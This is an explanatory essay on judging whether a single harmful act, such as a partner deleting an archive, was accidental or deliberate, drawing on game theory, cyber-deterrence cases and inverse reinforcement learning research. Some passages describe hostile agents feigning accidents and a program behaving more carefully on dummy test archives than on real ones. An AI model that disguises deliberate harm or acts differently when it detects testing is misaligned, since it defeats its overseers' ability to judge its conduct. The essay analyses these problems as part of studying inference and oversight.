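More recent programs use Bayes' rule to learn about their partners. The simplest one in *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) estimates its partner's probabilities of cooperating and uses them as its own in the next round. This "Bayesian tit-for-tat" does not represent intentions separately, so an accidental defection lowers its estimate as much as a deliberate one. A generous variant defects less often than its estimate of the partner would imply, so it tolerates some mistakes without identifying which defections were accidental.

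The program that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built does infer intentions. It also allows for the possibility that the partner was retaliating, which the photographer might overlook. If Alice refuses to help Bob just after Bob has refused to help someone, she may be a cooperator who now believes that Bob is selfish. To recognise this, the program must estimate what Alice believes about Bob as well as what she values. In simulations of evolution, the program outcompeted strategies such as tit-for-tat and kept cooperation going over a wider range of error rates.

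Its error model is epsilon-greedy, however. A stakes-sensitive version would assign a lower probability of selfishness to a partner who withheld a small gift, and a higher one if the gift was large. Suppose a partner who is equally likely to be selfish or altruistic withholds a gift. With an ε of 0.05 and two possible actions, the program would put the probability that the partner is selfish at about 97%, whatever the gift was worth. With Boltzmann choice and a β of 1, the probability would be 86% if the partner could have given up 1 for the recipient to gain 3, and 99% if it could have given up 2 for the recipient to gain 7.

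## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong error model?

An observer with the wrong error model may punish an accident or excuse an attack. How serious either mistake is depends on what the observer stands to gain or lose by retaliating.

### When retaliation pays

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a similar decision, in which a country that detects a cyberattack can't be sure who was behind it. In their model, the country gains something by retaliating against the real attacker and pays a price for retaliating against anyone else. Let G be the photographer's gain from retaliating against a hostile partner, and W the cost of retaliating against a benign one. If p is the probability that the partner is hostile, retaliation pays on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means

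p > W / (G + W).

Suppose a good partner is hard to replace, so G is 1 and W is 3. The photographer should then retaliate only if the probability of hostility is above 75%. In the earlier example with a harm of 10, an observer who assumes Boltzmann errors puts that probability at 99.6% and retaliates, while one who assumes a constant 1% error rate puts it at 50% and does not retaliate.

If benign partners actually slip at a constant rate of 1%, 10,000 partners produce 99 accidental deletions and 99 deliberate ones. An observer who assumes Boltzmann errors retaliates after all 198, gaining 99 from the deliberate cases and losing 297 from the accidental ones. If benign partners actually make Boltzmann errors, nearly all the deletions are deliberate. An observer who assumes constant errors excuses them and gives up a net gain of about 99.

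The choice of model affects the decision only when the threshold lies between the two verdicts. If G were 3 and W were 1, the threshold would be 25%, and both observers would retaliate.

The two observers' responses reverse when the harm is small. At a harm of 1 and a threshold of 25%, only the constant-error observer retaliates. If partners actually make Boltzmann errors, that observer punishes about 2,660 benign partners along with 73 hostile ones. Assuming constant errors can therefore make an observer too lenient about severe harm and too harsh about minor harm.

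The threshold may also depend on the harm. A hostile partner who has destroyed something valuable may do so again, so stopping such a partner is worth more when the harm is greater. If G equals H and W is 30, the threshold is 75% at a harm of 10 and 25% at a harm of 90. An observer who assumes constant errors should then retaliate once the harm exceeds 30, even though this observer doesn't treat severity as evidence of hostility and still puts its probability at 50%.

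Governments have both overlooked an adversary's attack and blamed an adversary for an attack it didn't make. Baliga and colleagues describe how the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. In 1998, the US Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that were the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

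### Feigned accidents

The calculation so far assumes that partners behave the same way however the photographer responds. But a partner who expects forgiveness for accidents has a reason to make deliberate harm look accidental. The following game shows how this changes the problem. Player 1 picks A, B or C. Picking A ends the game. Otherwise, player 2 learns only that player 1 did not pick A, and responds with X or Y. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

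| | Player 2 picks X | Player 2 picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 picks B | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 picks C | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

We can think of X as retaliating and Y as forgiving. B is then an innocent slip, since player 1 always does better with A, and C is a grab that benefits player 1 only if player 2 forgives it. Player 2 gains 1 by retaliating against C and loses 2 by retaliating against B, so retaliating is better than forgiving when the probability of C is above two-thirds.

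If player 2 assumes that player 1 makes no errors, player 2 might reason that player 1 would never pick B, so any departure from A must be C, and the right response is X. But a player 1 who expects X would never pick C either. Player 2 therefore needs an error model to explain why the game is still going.

Suppose first that trembles are equal, so that a player 1 who means to pick A picks B by mistake 1% of the time and C another 1%. Half of the departures from A are then C, which is below the two-thirds threshold for retaliation, so player 2 should forgive. But if player 2 always forgives, player 1 can earn 6 by picking C on purpose, and if player 1 always does that, player 2 should retaliate. In equilibrium, C must be twice as likely as B, so that player 2 is indifferent between forgiving and retaliating. Player 2 must also forgive half the time, so that C earns player 1 an average of 3,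 the same as A. Player 1 therefore picks C deliberately about 1% of the time, and half of all C moves are deliberate.

Now suppose that mistakes that lose player 1 more are much rarer, as Myerson's condition requires. If player 2 forgives more than a third of the time, C is worth more than 2 on average, so B is the worse mistake and almost every departure is C. Player 2 should then retaliate. If player 2 forgives less than a third of the time, C is the worse mistake, almost every departure is B, and player 2 should forgive. In the only equilibrium, player 2 forgives exactly a third of the time. C is then worth 2 on average, 1 less than A, so player 1 never picks it on purpose.

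This solution still requires C to be twice as likely as B, although the two mistakes are now equally bad for player 1. Myerson's condition only allows that ratio, while Boltzmann choice explains it. If player 1 has a β of 5 and player 2 forgives 35.6% of the time, C is worth 2.14 on average and B is worth 2. That small difference makes C twice as likely, and player 1 still picks A 98% of the time.

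Leniency therefore encourages the harmful move under both assumptions. With equal trembles, it tempts player 1 to fake a mistake. With stakes-sensitive errors, it also reduces how much player 1 loses by playing C by mistake, so even a player 1 who isn't scheming takes less care to avoid it.

The photographer faces the same problem when assuming a lapse rate. With a lapse rate of 2%, a single deletion never raises the probability of hostility above 50%, so a photographer with a threshold of 75% would excuse any single deletion, however severe. A partner who knew this could destroy the archive without fear of retaliation. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* similarly argues that a country's adversaries become more aggressive when they expect it not to be confident enough to retaliate.

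A hostile partner could also make a few minor mistakes first, to seem clumsy. If the photographer's estimate of the lapse rate rose from 2% to 10%, the highest probability of hostility after one deletion would fall from 50% to about 16%. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers can hide behind each other in a similar way. When one becomes more aggressive, the others become less suspect, so they attack more too. According to American authorities, for example, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

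One remedy is to commit to a response in advance. The photographer could announce that deleting the archive will end the partnership whatever the reason. That removes most of the incentive to fake an accident, but the photographer must also part with a good partner who deletes it by mistake. Baliga and colleagues find that commitment improves deterrence, but that the best policy may be to retaliate less when it is especially unclear who was responsible.

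### Conflicts that start with an accident

Refusing to excuse accidents can start a quarrel, because a benign partner may see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and respond in kind. W then includes the harm from the whole quarrel, which should make the photographer more cautious. But a larger W will hardly affect the decision of an observer who is nearly certain of hostility. At a harm of 10, the Boltzmann observer retaliates unless W is more than about 220 times G.

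Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, model how such quarrels begin and end. Successive generations of two groups play a game in which both do well if they cooperate, but neither knows whether the other group consists of people who always act badly. Sometimes one group mistakes a good action for a bad one and responds with a bad one, which starts a spiral of conflict. Later generations know little about how the conflict began. Eventually they conclude that it probably started by mistake and is therefore little evidence about the other group, so they try cooperating again.

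Conflict is weaker evidence that the other group is bad after many rounds than in the first round. Suppose two well-meaning groups have a 2% chance in each round of a misperception that starts a conflict, and that a conflict continues once it has started. In the first round, conflict is 50 times as likely if the other group is bad as if it is good. After 100 rounds, even well-meaning groups have an 87% chance of being in conflict, so conflict is only about 1.15 times as likely if the other group is bad.

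A group with the wrong error model may never reach that conclusion. The Boltzmann formula implies that, at a harm of 10, a good group would cause such a severe incident by mistake only once in 22,000 rounds. A group that believes this expects good groups to be in conflict after 100 rounds only 0.45% of the time. The ratio is therefore still about 220, and the group keeps fighting an opponent that may never have wanted conflict.

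*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about what an adversary wants, errors in observing what it did, and uncertainty about what each side believes about the other. All three could arise after a deletion. Even if the photographer privately accepts that the deletion was an accident, a partner who doesn't know this may prepare for retaliation, and those preparations may look hostile.

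### Wrong models in reward inference

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied how a wrong error model affects an observer's estimate of someone's values. Most of their results concern long records of behaviour, so only some apply to a single deletion.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that assuming a higher β makes a benign partner's mistake look exponentially less likely. This result does apply, because it concerns one choice. They also prove that guessing β too low does less damage when the person makes no mistakes, because the person's true reward function remains among the best explanations of the choice for any β, and a low β only makes the observer less confident. In their simulations, when people's choices were very noisy, observers who assumed a β of 1 did much worse than observers who estimated it. They advise anyone who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low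 side.

That advice is riskier for the photographer, whose partner may have reason to disguise a choice as a mistake. The people in these simulations had no such reason, because they were trying to show a robot what they wanted. Guessing a low β protects benign partners from unfair retaliation, but it also makes fair retaliation against hostile ones less likely. If the photographer assumes a β of 0.5 when the true value is 1, the probability of hostility at a harm of 10 drops from 99.6% to 60%, below the 75% threshold.

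In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when the observer is wrong about the kind of error. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or biased in other ways, and recorded up to 30 steps of their behaviour in small artificial environments. Observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann errors sometimes did worse than if they had kept their prior beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the agent values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

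Observers who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann errors. Even observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another did better.

The short-sighted example also applies to a single act, such as the partner's thoughtless deletion of the catalogue file. But the encouraging result about assuming the wrong amount of error can't safely be applied to one. At a harm of 10, assuming a β of 1 when the true value is 0.1 raises the observer's probability of hostility from 2.7% to 99.6%, even though the observer assumes the right kind of error. Chan and colleagues also didn't simulate anyone who made errors at a constant rate, so they didn't measure the effect of mistaking constant errors for Boltzmann ones.

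*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves theorems about that mismatch for an observer with unlimited data, who knows exactly how often the agent takes each action. If this observer assumes Boltzmann choice, it still identifies the agent's best actions correctly as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, as an epsilon-greedy agent does. An observer who assumes that agents never err has no such guarantee, because that model is not robust to any misspecification.

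Recovering how the agent ranks all its options is harder. The Boltzmann observer can do this only if the agent follows the Boltzmann rule and the observer is wrong only about β. Suppose the partner means to leave the archive alone, but mistakenly moves it to another disk as often as it mistakenly deletes it. The Boltzmann observer wrongly infers that the partner thinks moving the archive is as bad as deleting it. If the partner can only leave the archive or delete it, and deletes it by mistake 1% of the time, an observer who assumes a β of 1 infers that the partner would lose 4.6 by deleting it, whether the real loss is 5 or 5,000.

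The guarantee about best actions helps little after one deletion. With it, the photographer could learn from countless similar occasions that the partner nearly always leaves archives alone, but a single act can't show which action is most common.

Skalse and Abate prove that, even with unlimited data, none of the standard models guarantees correct inferences if the observer is wrong about how the agent expects its actions to turn out. Their longer treatment shows that the worst-case error in the inferred values can be large however small the mistake about outcomes. The photographer faces the same problem in judging a single act when the partner wrongly believes that a second copy exists.

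Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with values, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can, in the worst case, lead the observer to infer the opposite of what the agent wants. Their proof relies on agents that hardly care about anything. For example, partners with a λ of 0.0001 and −0.0001 would treat a small archive almost identically, though one is slightly benign and the other slightly hostile. Mistaking one for the other matters little to the photographer, who has about as much to fear from either.

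Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They first show that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred values, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see. They then assume, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive as someone's values shift in one direction, it doesn't become attractive again as the shift continues. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error.

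For rare harms, however, that average can be misleading. The gap is the average, over the situations the person encounters, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a benign partner slips 1% of the time and the observer assumes Boltzmann errors with a β of 1. At a harm of 10, the divergence is only 0.044, and if one choice in a thousand is like this, such choices add 0.000044 to the average. Yet after a deletion, the observer underestimates the probability of an accidental deletion by a factor of 220.

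## How can an observer find out which error model fits?

To choose between error models, an observer can count an agent's mistakes at several levels of stakes and see whether they become rarer as the stakes rise. But counting mistakes requires knowing what the agent wanted, and the observer needs an error model to work that out.

### One record, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that more observation can't resolve this circularity. It divides an agent into a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all its errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation could pick any reward function and find a planner that turns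 it into that behaviour.

Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they find that this measure favours absurd accounts. In these accounts, the partner might want nothing and act out of fixed habit, want whatever it does and never err, or hate everything it does and always pick the worst action available. Such accounts need little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a believable account is longer because it also has to specify how strong each of the partner's biases is.

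They also show, more worryingly for the photographer, that any sensible account has a mirror image, about equally simple, in which both the reward function and the planner are reversed. A benign partner who competently protects the archive behaves exactly like a hostile partner who wants to destroy it and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. People dismiss the hostile description at once and often agree with one another about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

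Boltzmann choice is one such assumption. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent follows it, an observer with unlimited data can work out how the agent would rank every possible way of behaving in the setting where it was observed. If the agent made no errors, the observer could usually identify only the best ways of behaving. Errors are informative because their frequencies show how much worse each option is.

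The assumption is also hard to refute. As long as no action has a probability of zero, any pattern of choices fits the Boltzmann formula for some set of values. If the partner mistakenly deletes 1% of folders whatever is in them, the photographer can conclude that the partner values them all equally. The flat error rate counts against Boltzmann choice only if the photographer has independent reason to think that the partner values some folders more than others.

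Wrong assumptions about values can also make correct answers look like errors. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked people which of two short clips of a delivery van they preferred. Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge how far the driving falls short of the best possible, whereas most earlier work assumed that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. In one of their illustrations, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost less by the end of its clip, because it hasn't hit the wall yet, so preferring the second is an error under the usual model but correct under the new one. The new model also predicted the 1,812 answers better, so some of the apparent noise under the usual model probably came from a wrong assumption about what people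 were judging.

### Comparing error rates at different stakes

Suppose the photographer assumes that the partner wants to keep its own files, and knows roughly what they are worth to it. The photographer can then count how often the partner deletes its own files by mistake. This measures how the partner errs without first settling how much it cares about anyone else. For a choice between two actions, the Boltzmann formula implies

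ln(P(error) / P(no error)) = −β × stakes.

If the photographer plots the left side against the stakes, Boltzmann errors form a straight line that slopes down with steepness β. Epsilon-greedy errors form a flat line. With a lapse rate, the line falls and then levels off. For a lapse rate of 2%, it levels off at −4.6, an error rate of 1%.

A flat line may also mean that the partner couldn't see which files were valuable. Pooling data from a careful partner and a careless one bends the line even if neither ever lapses, because the careless one makes nearly all the high-stakes mistakes. The test is therefore most reliable when it is applied to one agent at a time and the agent can see the stakes.

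Economists have developed formal tests for the levelling off. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define a tremble as a decision made at random, whatever the options are. They use three standard statistical tests to compare a model that allows trembles with a restricted version that sets their probability to zero. They also extend the method to experiments in which the same people make many choices, and apply it to data from a well-known experiment of this kind.

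Moffatt (2020), in *Experimetrics*, explains why such a term is needed. In a common model of choices between gambles, people misjudge the difference in value by a random amount that follows the normal curve. With a tremble added, the formula is

P(choosing an option) = (1 − ω) × Φ(d/σ) + ω/2,

where d is how much more the person values that option than the other, σ is the typical size of a misjudgment, Φ gives the area under the normal curve up to d/σ, and ω is the probability of a tremble. This is close to Boltzmann choice with a lapse rate. Without the tremble, a person whose better option is ahead by five times σ would choose the worse one about once in 3.5 million choices. A single mistake of that kind in the data can therefore distort the other estimates.

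Moffatt cites an experiment in which people chose a gamble that was worse by any standard about 1.5% of the time when they could. If all those choices were trembles, ω would be about 3%. Trembles may become rarer with practice, because people sometimes choose at random when they don't yet understand the task. Moffatt describes a version of the model in which ω shrinks by a constant proportion with each task. A lapse rate estimated from the partner's first week could therefore be too high for its eighth month.

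Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences face the same question. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, whereas Knox and colleagues also tried a model that estimates this chance from people's answers. But Knox and colleagues had already removed the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep with the van to not hitting one, judging them inattentive or confused. That makes sense for learning what attentive people want, but it also removes some of the clearest evidence of lapses, so a rate estimated from the remaining answers will probably be too low for people in general.

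A lapse rate is fairly easy to detect at moderate stakes. With β at 1 and stakes of 10, pure Boltzmann choice predicts one error in 22,000 choices, while a 2% lapse rate predicts one in 100. Over 300 choices, an agent with that lapse rate has a 95% chance of making at least one error, compared with about 1.4% for an agent that never lapses. But an observer can't tell from these choices whether the agent still lapses as often when it could destroy an archive.

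### Why severe harms resist the test

To find out how often a benign partner would destroy an archive by mistake, the photographer would need a large number of occasions on which it could have done so. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent opportunities is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−p × n).

If a partner errs at rate p, the chance of seeing no errors in n opportunities falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. An observer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 opportunities without an error. At one opportunity a day, that would take 82 years. If the partner makes a single mistake in that time, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

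The photographer has seen eight months of good conduct from the partner. Even if the partner had an opportunity to delete something irreplaceable by mistake on each of those roughly 240 days, the record shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.25%. If the photographer starts with the original 1% suspicion, and the partner must be either benign or hostile, the probability of hostility after the deletion could therefore be anywhere from 44% to nearly 100%.

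If the partner is a program, the photographer could run 30,000 copies of it on dummy archives, but the calculation assumes that the opportunities are independent. If the program nearly always responds to the same input in the same way, 30,000 identical runs give little more information than one. The photographer would have to vary the folders, instructions and file names as widely as they vary in real work. A program that can tell dummy archives from real ones may also be less careful with the dummies.

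An observer can also reduce the number of trials by testing the steps separately. Suppose the partner can delete the archive by mistake only if it selects the wrong folder and then fails to notice the name in the confirmation box. If each error happens less than 1% of the time and the two are independent, the combined rate is below one in 10,000. About 300 trials of each step would be enough to test this. This method works for slips but not for false beliefs, because a single false belief can cause both errors.

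The photographer might instead extend the curve from low-stakes mistakes to high-stakes ones, but that requires assuming its shape, as the experiments on people showed. Skalse and Abate prove that even inferences about what an agent wants may not carry over from one setting to another. If actions have different consequences in the two settings, even unlimited data from the first can fit reward functions that favour different actions in the second. For example, if the server keeps deleted files for 30 days, the partner's behaviour there may show how much it minds inconveniencing the photographer but not how much it minds destroying the photographer's work. Two partners who differed only in how much they minded destroying the work would behave identically until someone switched the safeguard off.

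### What a second harm adds

Suppose the partner deletes another of the photographer's archives a month later. Whether this settles the matter depends on whether a benign partner's errors are independent of one another.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people's errors are often not independent from one choice to the next. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If an observer already knows that the person just wants to get to work quickly, Boltzmann choice still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first. The model draws a new error at every choice, so past errors don't help predict future ones.

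Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead. A policy is a rule for acting in every situation, and its probability is proportional to

exp(β × the total reward the policy can expect to earn).

In this model, good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person with a slightly bad policy keeps it. If someone takes route A four days in a row, the model predicts route A again. In a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the model predicted people's actions far more accurately than ordinary Boltzmann choice, and about as accurately as a model trained on much more human data. The researchers knew the players' goal, whereas the photographer doesn't know the partner's, but the result is still good evidence that people repeat their mistakes.

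The photographer's conclusion after the second deletion can therefore vary widely. Suppose that 1% of benign partners would have deleted the first archive by mistake, that 99% of hostile ones would have done so on purpose, and that the probability of hostility after the first deletion was 50%. The table shows three ways to explain the 1% rate.

| Why benign partners delete archives | Hostile after one deletion | Hostile after two |
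|---|---|---|
| All of them slip 1% of the time, independently | 50% | 99% |
| One in ten is careless and slips 10% of the time; the rest never slip | 50% | 91% |
| One in a hundred believes that everything has a copy, and always deletes | 50% | 50% |

If slips are independent, the second deletion multiplies the odds by 99 again. It barely changes them if the mistakes come from a persistent false belief, because a benign partner who made the first mistake was bound to make the second.

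The photographer can make a second harm more informative by correcting the partner's belief that other copies exist after the first one. If the partner then deletes another archive, that belief no longer explains the deletion. The partner could still have slipped or be indifferent, since an indifferent partner has no reason to change its behaviour on learning that the photographer's only copy is at risk. The photographer would do better to run this second test with files that nobody needs, to avoid losing another archive.

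### When the odd act counts as noise

Some methods for inferring values from behaviour protect themselves against rare, extreme errors by giving each action its own reliability. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, start from the Boltzmann formula but replace the single β with a separate number, α, for every action, so that

P(action) is proportional to exp(α × the action's value).

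An α of 1 means that the action is a good guide to what the agent wants, and an α near 0 means that it is practically random. The method assumes beforehand that most actions have an α close to 1 and that a few may have an α close to 0. It estimates each action's α from its current guess about the agent's values, then revises that guess, giving less weight to actions with a low α. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

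Zheng and colleagues tried this on more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, to learn which roads drivers with passengers prefer. They deliberately included some trips by empty taxis and some obvious detours, which together made up about 10% of the training data. Their method predicted the routes of ordinary trips better than one that treated every trip as equally reliable, and better than a version that assumed extreme unreliability was much less likely.

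But their definition of noise covers both new drivers who don't know the roads and dishonest drivers who take a longer route to increase the fare. Someone who wants to learn about the roads can ignore both, but a passenger who wants to know whether the driver is honest can't, because the detour may be the only evidence of dishonesty.

The photographer could make the same mistake. Suppose 1% of the partner's actions have an α of 0 and the rest have an α of 1, which is Boltzmann choice with a 1% lapse rate. At a harm of 10, a benign partner would then delete the archive about 0.5% of the time, and 99% of those deletions would be unreliable actions. An observer who fits one set of values to the whole record will infer from eight months of good conduct that the partner is benign, treat the deletion as noise, and leave the suspicion of hostility at 1%. An observer with the same error model who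 considers that the deletion may have been deliberate, and compares how likely it is under each explanation, will raise that suspicion to 67%.

The reliability scores are more useful for finding acts that deserve investigation. Zheng and colleagues also used them to pick out the unoccupied taxis. A low score shows only that an action doesn't fit the values inferred from the rest of the record, so an observer needs other evidence to find out why.

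### Evidence beyond the error rate

What the partner does next is one useful kind of evidence. If the partner reports the deletion at once and gives up a weekend to recover what it can, it makes an effort that an indifferent partner would rather avoid. An apology takes almost no effort, so it is much weaker evidence. Even a laborious repair may come from a partner who fears losing access to the server. The absence of a repair is informative only if the partner knows what it has done.

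The photographer can also check whom the partner's errors benefit. If each slip were equally likely to help or hurt the partner, six in a row would all help it about once in 64 times. Such a run is evidence against random slips, but as in the coordination games, it doesn't distinguish intent from selective carelessness. The photographer may have nearly as much reason to stop sharing a server with a selectively careless partner as with one that does harm on purpose.

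Records of how the partner reached its decision can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same act. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he holds that pair. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. These motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, its code could reveal which calculation it made. Similarly, the photographer could check the partner's records for a search for backups, or for a command typed one line away from the one the partner meant.

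Records from before the deletion are the most useful. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading an agent's internal workings requires knowing what its labels refer to. A log entry that reads "backup checked" is evidence that the partner mistakenly believed there was a second copy, but only if the partner had looked for a backup of this archive and not just confirmed that the backup program was running.
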